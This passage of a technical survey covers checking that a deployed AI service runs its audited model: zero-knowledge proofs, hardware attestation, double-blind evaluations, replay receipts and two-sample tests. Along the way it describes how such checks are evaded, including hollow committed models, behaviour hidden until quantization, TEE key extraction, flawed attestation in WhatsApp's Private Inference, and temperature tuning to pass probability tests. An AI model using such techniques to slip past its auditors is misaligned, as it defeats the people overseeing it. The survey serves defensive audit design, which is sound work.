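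If the operator publishes the commitment before the auditor reveals the test questions, the operator can't tailor the weights to them. It can then prove how many of the model's answers were correct without revealing the weights. But the operator has to see the questions to produce the proof, so the auditor can't reuse them. Running the test inside a trusted execution environment can keep the questions secret as well.

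### A credit model as a test case

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, first posted in October 2025 and since revised, describes a framework called ZKMLOps that makes zero-knowledge proofs a routine part of running AI systems. In its main example, a lender has to show an audit firm that its credit-risk scores come from the approved model without revealing the model's weights, which are a trade secret.

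During setup, the framework gathers everything that defines the computation: the compiled circuit (the list of additions and multiplications), the weights converted to whole numbers, and the lookup tables. It serialises them in a fixed order and hashes the result to get the digest H(M). The auditor also needs to know that the lender used real test cases, so a Merkle root fixes the set of inputs the regulator has approved. The proof shows that the model with digest H(M) gives the score y for the input x, and that x belongs to the approved set.

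The audit firm receives the proof, a key for checking it, H(M) and the Merkle root. None of these reveals what is in the bundle. Unless someone has examined or tested the model behind H(M), the proof establishes only that the scores come from one fixed, unknown model.

The experiments ran on an Apple M4 Pro workstation with two existing proof programs, ezkl and snarkjs:

| Model | Parameters | Program | Time to prove |
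| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression on census data | 110 | ezkl | 0.61 s |
| The same | 110 | snarkjs | 0.41 s |
| Small neural network for credit risk | 7,800 | ezkl | 0.74 s |
| MobileNet-v2 (images), smallest version | 415,000 | ezkl | 7.9 s |
| MobileNet-v2, largest version | 3.5 million | ezkl | 7.8 s |

For the first two models, the proofs were 21 to 33 kilobytes and took 0.15 to 0.33 seconds to check. The logistic regression runs in 4.7 microseconds without a proof, and proving makes it about 100,000 times slower.

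The MobileNet times hardly vary, although the largest version does 30 times as many multiplications as the smallest. According to the paper, this is because ezkl pads every circuit to a power of two, and all five versions tested were padded to the same size. Each version ran only once, so the measurements need repeating before anyone uses them to plan an audit.

The main limitation is that the proof covers the converted, or quantised, circuit rather than the original model. The original model computes with fractions, and rounding them to whole numbers can change a result by up to one part in a thousand. If a lender refuses applicants who score below 0.5, one who scores 0.5004 on the original model could score 0.4999 on the circuit. The proof would then be valid for the circuit but show a refusal that the original model did not make. The paper advises the IT architect planning the proof to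 check that the error is within the regulator's tolerance and, if necessary, to raise the precision or prove a separate limit on the error.

These proofs may also become less trustworthy over time. Both programs rely on a 254-bit elliptic curve, and anyone who could break it could forge proofs. The paper treats this risk as acceptable because a credit audit matters for only five to ten years, but the curve may not stay secure that long if Valsorda is right about 256-bit curves. Proofs built only from hash functions avoid this problem but are larger.

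Finally, a lender could keep proving claims about the approved bundle while its live service runs another model. The paper calls this the deployment integrity gap and leaves it to other methods, such as remote attestation.

### From GPT-2 to 400 billion parameters

Credit models are much smaller than language models. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that ZKML, a 2024 system, took 3,652 seconds on 128 virtual processors to prove one run of GPT-2, an early language model. zkLLM, also from 2024, proved a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in 803 seconds on one graphics processor. ZKAudit, from the same year, was closer to an audit. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* describes it as a way to prove properties of a model's training and data, and to check for censorship or copyrighted material, without revealing the weights or the data. Its models were an image classifier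 and a recommendation system.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) applies a system called FlashProve to the largest model so far, Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for any one token (a short piece of text). Solberg's *Sable* (2026) proves every layer of a 32-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets an auditor choose the test text for a committed model, and took 131 seconds for 512 tokens on its largest model, which has 13 billion parameters. SLP, another 2026 system, handles a 70-billion-parameter model by proving only a sample of the computation.

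| System | Parameters | Time to prove | Hides the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZKML (2024) | 81 million | 3,652 s | Yes |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 803 s | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | 13 billion | 131 s for 512 tokens | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 93 s for 4,096 tokens | No |
| SLP (2026) | 70 billion | 1,259 s for 5 of 163 blocks | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

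The hardware differs, so the times are only a rough guide. Much of the progress depends on graphics processors. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports taking 526 seconds to prove 16 tokens of GPT-2 Large on 32 CPU threads.

Solberg notes that FlashProve's default proof checks only one token, the model's most likely next one after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check the random choice of words that most chatbots use, and a reply that the operator has cut short still passes. Sable checks the whole reply, including the random choices and the stopping point. But each Sable proof leaks a little information, and about 20,000 of them would expose a secret model's weights, so Solberg recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

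### Proving the model that customers use

Large models have the same rounding problem as the credit model. The most likely token differs between FlashProve's whole-number version of Maverick and the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Over a long answer, the two versions would almost certainly produce different text.

Solberg proposes that operators serve the whole-number version to customers, so that the proof describes the exact model customers use. The declaration and the audit would then have to cover that version. It is somewhat less accurate than the original. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Sable's whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model scored 81.8%, against 83.2% for the original.

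Song instead leaves the service unchanged and proves randomly chosen pieces of the original computation, allowing for normal rounding. In tests on five models, the method rejected none of 1.85 million honestly computed blocks. However, its default settings guarantee detection only if at least half of the computation, or half of the generated tokens, is wrong. Lowering the threshold to a tenth makes a proof take 6.6 times as much work to produce. The largest model for which Song proved a full reply with the complete set of checks had only 0.6 billion parameters.

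A proof about committed weights also doesn't show that the model is good. Song cites an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a supplier commits to a nominally huge model whose weights are mostly zeros or simple patterns, so running it takes very little computation. Every proof is still valid because the answers do come from those weights. An audit report on the same commitment gives customers some protection, since the auditor will have tested the hollow model and found its answers poor.

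The cost depends mainly on how many answers the operator has to prove. Solberg puts a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, so 1,000 audit questions of that length would cost about $64, which is small compared with an auditor's fee, and take 26 hours on one graphics processor. Proving every answer to every customer would cost much more, because a proof with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as the answer itself. Song reports that a proof with FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to read the same text.

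Checking samples is faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to all the intermediate values of a run in 5.8 milliseconds and then opens a few of them. zkLLM took 388 seconds on the same 7-billion-parameter model. The verifier sees the opened values and weights, so the method is less suitable for an operator with a secret model.

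Song suggests proving at most 1% of replies. The operator commits to every reply as it sends it, and an unpredictable draw later selects which ones it has to prove. Like random checks for false declarations, this would probably catch an operator that secretly used a cheaper model for hundreds of replies, but not one that did so for a single customer's question.

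## Using hardware to show that the audited system is the one running

An operator can sign an accurate declaration, have an auditor confirm it, register both documents, and then serve customers a different system. Every signature and digest still matches because the documents haven't changed. The operator's own logs don't prove which system is running either. Sokolov (2026) points out in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that the software writing the log is the software whose identity is in doubt, so a correctly signed log can describe a model that never ran.

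In remote attestation, a chip that the operator did not make signs a record of the software the machine has loaded. Zero-knowledge proofs can also show that an answer came from a particular model, but producing one takes many times longer than producing the answer, while hardware protection now often adds a few percent to the running time.

### How remote attestation works

The details differ between manufacturers, but the procedure is roughly this:

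1. Measured boot: when the machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next piece before handing over control. The chain runs from the firmware through the operating system to the program that serves the model. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
2. Recording: the chip combines the measurements in a register that software can extend but not overwrite. For components c_1, c_2, …, it computes r_i = H(r_{i−1} ‖ H(c_i)), starting from a string of zeros. The final value depends on every component and on their order.
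3. Challenge: the relying party sends a new nonce (a random number).
4. Signing: the chip signs the register values, the nonce and a small block of data from the running program. The private key comes from a secret that the manufacturer put into the chip, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
5. Checking: the relying party verifies the certificate, the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurements with the values it expects.

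Without the nonce, an operator could save a report from a day when the machine ran the audited system and present it for years. The program's block of data usually contains a public key that the program generated at startup, and the relying party encrypts its messages with that key. Without this key, the operator could pass the challenge to a machine running the audited system and answer the relying party's messages from another machine.

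A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many ordinary computers, can sign such reports, but it doesn't stop an administrator from interfering with a program after it has loaded. A trusted execution environment (TEE), often called an enclave, also isolates the program from the machine's owner and encrypts its memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do this for a whole virtual machine, and NVIDIA's recent graphics processors (GPUs) extend the protection to the chips that run the model.

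The software inside the enclave can still undo this protection. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an enclave that accepts remote logins. An administrator could log in and change the code after the chip has signed its measurements, so the operator has to remove such features before launch.

A matching measurement also means little to someone who doesn't know which software produces it. Reproducible builds solve this because anyone who compiles the published source code gets the same file, bit for bit, and therefore the same measurement. Customers don't have to rebuild the software themselves. Trask and colleagues note that every honest person who rebuilds it gets the same value, so a single person who publishes a mismatch can expose a substitution. The lowest layers, such as the processor's firmware, are closed-source, so the relying party has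 to trust the chip's manufacturer for those.

In RATS, the Internet's standard architecture for remote attestation, a separate party called the verifier compares the chip's report with the expected measurements and sends its conclusion to the relying party. Few customers could make this comparison themselves, so a verifier helps, but only if it is independent of the operator.

### Connecting the machine to the declaration

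Startup measurements normally cover the program that serves the model but not the weights, which are often many gigabytes and downloaded separately. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a service that solves this by including the expected digests of the weights, tokenizer and configuration in the measured software. A loader hashes the downloaded files and starts the model only if the hashes match those digests, so changing the model changes the measurement.

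*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) instead has the program hash the weights once at startup and include that digest in every later report. *KNOX* (2026) does much the same and adds a digest of each input and output. The operator can then use the same software for several models, but the relying party has to compare the weights' digest as well as the measurement.

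A declaration is a natural source for the expected values. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes something similar for a public agency that uses a language model to assess grant applications. The agency signs a list of the approved digests for the model, scoring rubric, prompt template and software, and publishes it in a transparency log. An independent verifier compares each hardware report with the list, so the agency can't quietly redefine the correct configuration afterwards.

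An operator could add the same information to its declaration:

```json
"runtime": {
  "source_code": "web address",
  "measurement": "m_S",
  "oldest_firmware_accepted": "version number"
}
```

Here m_S is the measurement of the serving software. Because the declaration D contains m_S, the software can't contain h_D, for the same reason that a declaration and an audit report can't contain each other's digests. The software can instead read D when it starts, check its files against the digests in D, and put h_D into the block of data that the chip signs. The customer then finds the same h_D in the audit report and in the chip's report. If the measurement in the chip's report is m_S, the customer also knows the software won't load files that D doesn't list.

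A routine security patch to the operating system changes m_S, and operators shouldn't have to choose between leaving a server unpatched and getting a new audit. The declaration's change rules could let the auditor review the changed source code and sign a short supplement.

The operator can also cheat without altering the attested machine, by connecting inspectors to it and everyone else to ordinary servers. Each customer's software therefore has to check its own connection. An independently written app or browser extension would be better for this than a web page from the operator, who could change the page so that it always reports success.

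### The three protocols of Attestable Audits

In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the audit runs inside a TEE. In each protocol, the enclave first generates a key pair and publishes a hardware-signed report containing the public key. The model's provider and the auditor check the report and encrypt their files to that key, so neither has to show its files to the other.

| Protocol | What the enclave does | What the record binds |
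| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare (optional) | Compresses the model M into a smaller, quantized version M_q | The digests of M and M_q |
| Audit | Runs the auditor's code and test data on M_q | The digests of M_q and of the audit material, and the result R |
| Inference | Answers a user's prompt p with a reply x | The digest of M, and p, x and R |

The records of the first two protocols go into a transparency log. Before serving users, the inference enclave downloads these records and includes them in its own hardware-signed report, so users can see which audit applies before they send a prompt. The provider then loads the model, and the enclave hashes it and shuts down if the digest is wrong. Each reply comes with a signed record, which the user could later show to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed a problem.

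According to the text, the audit protocol's record binds the result R, but the pseudocode signs only the digests of the model and the audit material and publishes R separately. If a programmer followed the pseudocode exactly, someone could replace R with a better score and publish it next to a genuine record. Adding R to the signed data, as the inference protocol does, would fix this.

A more basic weakness of the prepare protocol is that its record proves only that M_q came from M, not that the two behave alike. Schnabl and colleagues intend the protocol to let a provider audit M_q and deploy M, on the grounds that one approximates the other. But research cited in Sharif's draft shows that attackers can hide behaviour that appears only after quantization. It is safer for the operator to serve the exact version that the auditor tested.

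The records also leave out the operator's system prompt, tools and filters, unless the operator builds them into the measured software.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested the design on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, with the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct quantized to 4 bits. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge (MMLU), news summaries and toxic replies. They repeated the tests without an enclave on ordinary processors, and on a GPU with the same model at 16 bits:

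| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy | Toxic replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enclave, 4 cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| Ordinary processor, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary processor, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| GPU | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

With 500 questions, the margin of error on each accuracy figure is about 4.4 percentage points, so the small differences between the first three rows are probably due to chance. The GPU's lead is larger, and the paper attributes it to the higher precision and to a difference in how much text the model could take in at once.

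The paper puts the cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but this figure compares the ordinary four-core processor with the GPU ($2.61 against $0.12). The table implies that the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU ($5.80 against $0.12).

Little of the slowness and cost came from the enclave's security. With the same number of cores, the enclave was only 10% slower than the ordinary machine. It cost about twice as much because it needed a larger rented machine, and both were slow because language models run badly on CPUs. Nitro couldn't use a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that GPUs with TEE support couldn't yet work together.

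That limit no longer applies. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared runs with confidential computing on and off on a machine with eight B200 GPUs. Turning it on slowed a 229-billion-parameter model by about 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. With badly configured software, the loss was 30% to 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this market, and they did not measure how long startup or attestation took.

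The GPU computes at full speed. The delay comes from encrypting what passes between it and the main processor, which adds at least 12 microseconds to every instruction the processor sends. Generating one token can take hundreds of instructions, but well-configured software records the whole sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction.

Auditors who want to look inside a model can't always use this shortcut. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. The enclave made the model take 6.7% longer with standard software and 33.4% longer with a tool that copies out the model's internal activations. The second delay was larger because the tool has to run code between the recorded steps. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil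 supplied the enclave platform, think a redesigned tool could avoid some of the delay. Even without a redesign, the extra computing time is a small part of the cost of an audit.

### The double-blind evaluation of Gemini

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the test prompts.

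The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, the non-profit institute that Brundage founded, tested it first with prompts that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never shown to any model. These prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

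The non-profit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the open-source software that coordinated the work. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes an earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in 2024. That trial used only public material, with GPT-2 as the model and a five-row sample of a biology dataset as the benchmark.

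For AVERI's test, the enclave was a virtual machine on Google Cloud, with Intel's TDX and one NVIDIA H100 GPU. Trask and colleagues set out the general procedure:

1. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
2. Each party asks the enclave for a signed report of its software and checks it.
3. If necessary, each party uploads a mock version of its model or benchmark, so that the other can write compatible code.
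4. Both upload their real files and code, blacking out any passages they want to keep secret.
5. Each reviews the other's code. The enclave runs it only when both have approved.
6. The enclave releases the result to one or both parties, as they agreed beforehand.

The blacked-out code might copy the other side's secrets out of the enclave, so a program checks that it uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data over a network. In the pilot, however, Gemini relied on some proprietary functions that Google judged too difficult to replace, so nobody outside Google could inspect all the code, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted.

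Outsiders can't verify the outcome of the evaluation because Trask and colleagues don't publish a score, the number of prompts, the hardware-signed report, or a digest of the weights. Their overhead figure of less than 5% comes from a 2023 article by NVIDIA, not from the pilot.

Even a published hardware report would have left outsiders relying heavily on Google. Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its services signed and verified the report. The source code for the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds because those builds include private signing keys. Trask and colleagues acknowledge these problems and plan to work on them.

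AVERI's own staff also judged the model's answers, so a report from the enclave could be used to authenticate the answers but not the score. To link the score to the test, AVERI would have to sign an audit report containing the digests of the weights, prompts and answers.

The paper also does not show that the tested weights are the ones running in the public Gemini service. Google supplied the weights, and Trask and colleagues do not describe any check that they matched the public version. Publishing a digest of the tested weights would give outsiders a reference for comparison, but Google would also have to run the public service in an enclave that reported the same digest.

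The pilot showed that a large developer was willing to put a proprietary model into such an arrangement. According to Trask and colleagues, it also showed that legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle than computing time.

### Tying one outcome to one machine

An enclave's report can also cover a single event, such as an AI agent approving a refund. The data that the chip signs has room for a digest, so the program can insert a digest of what the agent did.

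Sokolov tried this with a TPM. The test used an invented record of an agent's action, and a register that held a measurement standing in for the model. The TPM signed the register values together with the nonce and the digest of the action's outcome. Sokolov then checked the signed report, called a quote, in four situations:

| Situation | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Correct model measurement and a new nonce | "Attested" |
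| A different model measurement | "Contested": the signature is valid, but the register doesn't match |
| An old quote in reply to a new nonce | "Expired" |
| A forged outcome with a genuine quote | Rejected, because the quote contains a different digest |

The second result matters most for a linked declaration. The agent's record may look correct and carry a valid signature even though the hardware reports a different model from the one the operator declared.

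The experiment tested only the logic, because the TPM was an emulator, an ordinary program that imitates the chip. Whoever controls the computer can also control the emulator and its key, so an outsider can't rely on its signature. The measurement was a made-up digest, not the hash of a real model file. Sokolov states both limits and says the next step is a study with real hardware and a real model.

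Sokolov's method works even if the model chooses its words partly at random, because the quote covers the output the model actually produced. It can't show that the model would give the same answer again. Testing that would require replaying the request.

### Faults in a real deployment

WhatsApp's Private Inference uses enclaves on a much larger scale. Messages on WhatsApp are encrypted so that its owner, Meta, can't read them, but AI features such as summaries need the plain text. Meta therefore processes the text in enclaves built on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* describes the security firm's review of the system before launch, which found 28 problems, eight of them severe. Four of them show how a valid hardware report can mislead:

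| Problem | Consequence | Meta's fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The enclave loaded some settings after the measurement | An insider could make it run extra code without changing the measurement | Strict checks on those settings |
| The measurement left out hardware descriptions supplied by the host machine | A malicious host could gain access to protected memory | A new startup program that verifies the descriptions |
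| The app believed what the firmware reported about its own version | Outdated, vulnerable firmware could pass as current | A check against AMD's signed certificate, with a minimum version |
| The report contained no nonce or time | Someone who broke into one enclave could reuse its report indefinitely | A random value from each connection in the report |

Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the 28 problems completely and four partly. It left eight minor ones unfixed and gave its reasons in the published audit report. Trail of Bits regards the problems as faults in this system, not in the idea of a TEE, but expects other developers to make the same mistakes.

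The first fault in the table is especially relevant to declarations because operators often keep the system prompt and filter rules in settings files so that staff can change them easily. If the enclave loads those files after the measurement and nothing checks their digests, the operator can rewrite the prompt and the hardware report will still match. An auditor should change each declared file in turn and confirm that the enclave either does not start or reports a different value. Trail of Bits likewise recommends negative testing, which checks what happens when a component misbehaves.

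Meta has also made progress towards letting outside researchers rebuild its software, but Trail of Bits found that full reproducibility was still difficult.

### Trusting the chip and its owner

This hardware evidence is only as reliable as the chip's manufacturer. If the manufacturer's signing keys leak, or it certifies a key that doesn't belong to a genuine chip, an attacker can produce valid reports for software that never ran. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave gives strong protection as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't work together against the user. That argument is weaker for the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, because Amazon supplies both the cloud and the enclave technology. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that a relying party can choose which report to believe. But the model and the test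 questions would then be in several enclaves, and a flaw in any enclave could expose both.

Researchers have also broken TEEs. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that software alone can extract the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's first SEV-SNP processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets through a device attached to the machine's memory. Fully fixing either one requires changes to the processor itself. A flaw in the main processor can also affect the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) notes that the protected virtual machine configures the GPU, and that anyone who compromises the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection.

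Designers often exclude physical attacks from the threats their systems are meant to resist. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting properties of large models, does so explicitly. This is reasonable for most cloud customers, who worry about outsiders. *TEE Anchor* points out that an attacker who can't get into a guarded data centre can't attach anything to its machines.

The person checking a declaration is worried about the operator, and an operator that owns its servers can open them whenever it likes, even if guards and locked doors keep everyone else out. Remote attestation is therefore more convincing when the operator rents its machines from an independent cloud company, which would have to help with any physical attack. The declaration should name the company that hosts the machines, and the verifier should accept reports only from chips that this company has registered. Meta added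 controls of this kind to WhatsApp's system, limiting which processors it would trust.

The verifier should also reject processors and firmware with known flaws, and repeat the check regularly, because a chip that was secure at the audit may not be a year later. These measures make cheating difficult for an ordinary company but probably wouldn't stop a government that runs its own data centres. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways to govern AI systems in use and rated none of them adequate against a deployer with a state's resources.

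## Checking a running service by replay and by testing its behaviour

Many AI services offer no remote attestation, so an auditor can only infer what a service is running from its answers. An auditor who also has a copy of the declared model can rerun individual requests on the copy and check whether the answers match, or collect many answers from both the service and the copy and compare the two sets statistically.

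### Why the same request can give different answers

In principle, replay is simple: the operator logs every request with its settings and a digest of the answer, and the auditor reruns some of the requests on the declared weights and compares digests. The model chooses words at random, but the auditor should be able to reproduce those choices if the log includes the random seed.

On ordinary services, however, the digests rarely match. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the model Qwen-3-235B gave 80 different answers to one input in 1,000 runs, although it was set to pick the most likely token every time. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues sent 100 questions to commercial services with the same setting, and none of the answers exactly matched those from their own copy of the model.

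Rounding can make a model answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers matters. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because each 4 disappears in rounding, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. A GPU splits long sums into parts, and the split can depend on how many other customers' requests are in the same batch. The order also changes with the GPU type and software version. Usually the effect is too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

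A deterministic mode fixes the order of every addition regardless of the batch. It works only if the auditor uses the same type of GPU and the same software versions as the operator.

### EigenAI's receipts

Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, describe a service built this way in February 2026. Its operators put up a deposit through EigenLayer, a blockchain-based system, and lose it if a committee of verifiers finds that they published a false answer. The operator signs a receipt for each answer, which mainly contains:

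- an identifier for the model's weights
- the type of GPU
- a digest of the request, including the seed, the settings and the software versions
- a digest of the output
- the location of an encrypted copy of the request and the answer.

To check an answer, an auditor follows these steps:

1. Download the record and verify the operator's signature on the receipt.
2. Start the same software package, identified by its digest, with the same GPU driver and the same type of GPU.
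3. Rerun the request with the recorded seed and settings.
4. Hash the output and compare it with the digest in the receipt.

The procedure leaves out the step in which an outside auditor gets the plain text of the request from the customer who sent it. The auditor needs this step because the stored request is encrypted and the system releases the key only to verifiers' enclaves.

Alves and colleagues ran 1,000 prompts on two machines with NVIDIA H100 GPUs. All 10,000 runs matched bit for bit, and outputs also matched in further tests that varied the batch size by 20% or ran other jobs on the same GPU. Determinism made answers take only about 1.8% longer. No outputs matched between an H100 and the older A100. However, the hash in the main experiment covered the model's raw scores for each token as well as the text, and the scores differed by about one part in ten million, so much of the text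 may have been identical. A receipt should state whether its output digest covers the scores, since a digest of the text alone would still match despite more harmless differences.

Some of NVIDIA's mathematical software remains closed-source, so auditors can't inspect everything that affects the result. Outside tools may also return something different on the day of the replay, so the log has to include what each tool originally returned, along with any retrieved documents.

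To link such receipts to a declaration, the operator should use the digest of the weights, h_W, as the model identifier and list the GPU type and software versions in the declaration. The auditor should choose which logged requests to replay, and only after the operator has signed the receipts. If 200 randomly chosen answers all match, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most 1.5% of the logged answers would fail to match. Customers can also forward the answers and receipts they received to the auditor, which would expose an operator that kept some conversations out of the log.

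### Replay that allows for rounding

Few services run in a deterministic mode. Karvonen and colleagues propose Token-DiFR, which works without one if the auditor knows the service's seed. The auditor feeds the request and the service's finished answer through the declared model in a single pass, which is often three to five times as fast as generating the answer again. At each position, the auditor works out which token the model would have chosen with that seed. If the service chose a different token, the score is the gap between the two tokens. Rounding produces a few small gaps, while a different model produces more and larger ones.

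In tests on three models, over 98% of tokens matched exactly when both sides were honest. The method could distinguish a 4-bit copy of a model from the original almost perfectly with 300 tokens of output. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's short-term memory of the conversation at 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, and the smallest were sometimes undetectable. For one model, the basic score could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the declared 1.0 when the honest runs came from several types of GPU.

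Without the seed, an auditor can still measure how probable the service's text is under the declared model. A dishonest operator can defeat this check by adjusting the temperature of a compressed model until its average on this measure matches the original model's. This adjustment did not defeat the seeded comparison. For openly available models, auditors can also do without a seed by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the random choice.

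### Tang's proposal for models that stay secret

All these methods need the weights. In August 2026 Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, suggested how outsiders might eventually replay the tests of a secret model. The talk, *safety cases we can check together 2*, was prompted by an invitation to help SpaceXAI publish its "For You" recommendation engine. Tang objected that releasing the weights could help fraudsters and still wouldn't show which system was running. The proposal has three steps:

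1. The developer includes a hash of each deployed snapshot in the model's public name, and makes the snapshot replayable through deterministic inference.
2. The safety tests run in a trusted execution environment, which records complete transcripts and the hashes of the inputs.
3. The developer puts the same files in escrow, meaning that a third party keeps them until a condition fixed in advance is met. Tang's example is that public models already surpass the model on every risk the developer tracks. Anyone can then check the hash and the transcripts.

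If the weights are never released, because the condition is never met or the developer breaks its promise, the hash still shows whether two documents refer to the same snapshot, and the enclave's record still shows which snapshot produced the test results. But outsiders can't replay any answers. The developer could attach the tested model's hash to answers from a cheaper model, and the prospect of a later release would no longer deter it.

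The escrow holder could fill much of this gap by replaying customers' requests privately and signing the results. Tang also suggests using zero-knowledge proofs until the release to show that the committed model produced particular outputs. In either case, the escrow holder should hash the files on the day they arrive and reproduce some of the recorded answers. Otherwise, faulty files could go unnoticed for years. It should also keep the software and a suitable GPU because, given EigenAI's results, an exact replay in 2034 may require hardware from 2026. Someone other than the developer should decide when the condition for release has been met.

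### How a two-sample test works

When replay is impossible, an auditor can compare many answers from the service with many from a trusted copy of the declared model. A two-sample test checks whether the sets differ by more than chance would explain.

Suppose the auditor asks the running service and the declared model to name a colour 100 times each, and the declared model answers "blue" 60% of the time. Even if the service runs the same model, the two counts of "blue" will usually differ a little. They will differ by 14 or more in about 5% of such tests, so an auditor who reports a mismatch whenever the difference is at least 14 has a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

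If the operator has switched to a model that answers "blue" 40% of the time, the counts differ by 20 on average, and the test has about an 83% chance of detecting the switch. This chance is called the test's power. If the operator sends only a tenth of requests to the cheaper model, the share of "blue" falls from 60% to 58%, and the power drops to about 6%, barely above the false-alarm rate. Raising it to 80% would take about 9,500 answers from each side, because detecting a difference one tenth as large takes about 100 times as many answers.

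### Detection rates since 2024

Practical tests use several prompts and more of each answer. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) asked models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia, about ten times each. Their test checks whether two answers from different sources have the same token in the same position less often than two answers from the same source. They applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

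*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The auditor ranks that answer by probability among many answers from a local copy of the model. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The test was better than Gao's method at detecting most of the compressed models, but neither could reliably detect 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral.

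In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a test similar to the colour example. They ask five simple multiple-choice questions 50 times each and compare the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted service. For each question they compute a chi-squared statistic, which adds up the squared differences between actual and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. They then combine the five results into one. An audit costs at most five cents for the four models they priced.

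A serious difficulty is that honest operators also change a model's answers, for instance by setting another temperature or adding a default system prompt. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that allows for this. Such settings tend to shift the probability of all the answers under the declared model, whereas a substitute model used for some requests produces a few very improbable answers. The test adjusts for the general shift and then counts the outliers. On 26 services that appeared honest, its false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%.

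| Study | What the service ran instead | Share of requests | Requests per test | Detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues | Compressed or watermarked copy | All | 250 | 77% (median) |
| Miao and colleagues | Another of 16 models | All | 250 | Over 99.5% of verdicts correct, for four claimed models |
| Mei and colleagues | Model from another family | 10% | 200 | 99–100% |
| Mei and colleagues | Smaller or cheaper model from the same family | 10% | 200 | 73–100% |
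| Mei and colleagues | Previous release of the same model | 10% | 200 | 0–69% |
| Mei and colleagues | 4-bit copy of a Qwen model | All | 200 | Under 1% |

These tests are good at detecting a completely different model but much less reliable at detecting a closely related one. The last row covers three services that openly offered 4-bit versions. For 4-bit versions of a Gemma model, the detection rate was also about 1% with short answers, but ranged from 2% to 53% with longer ones.

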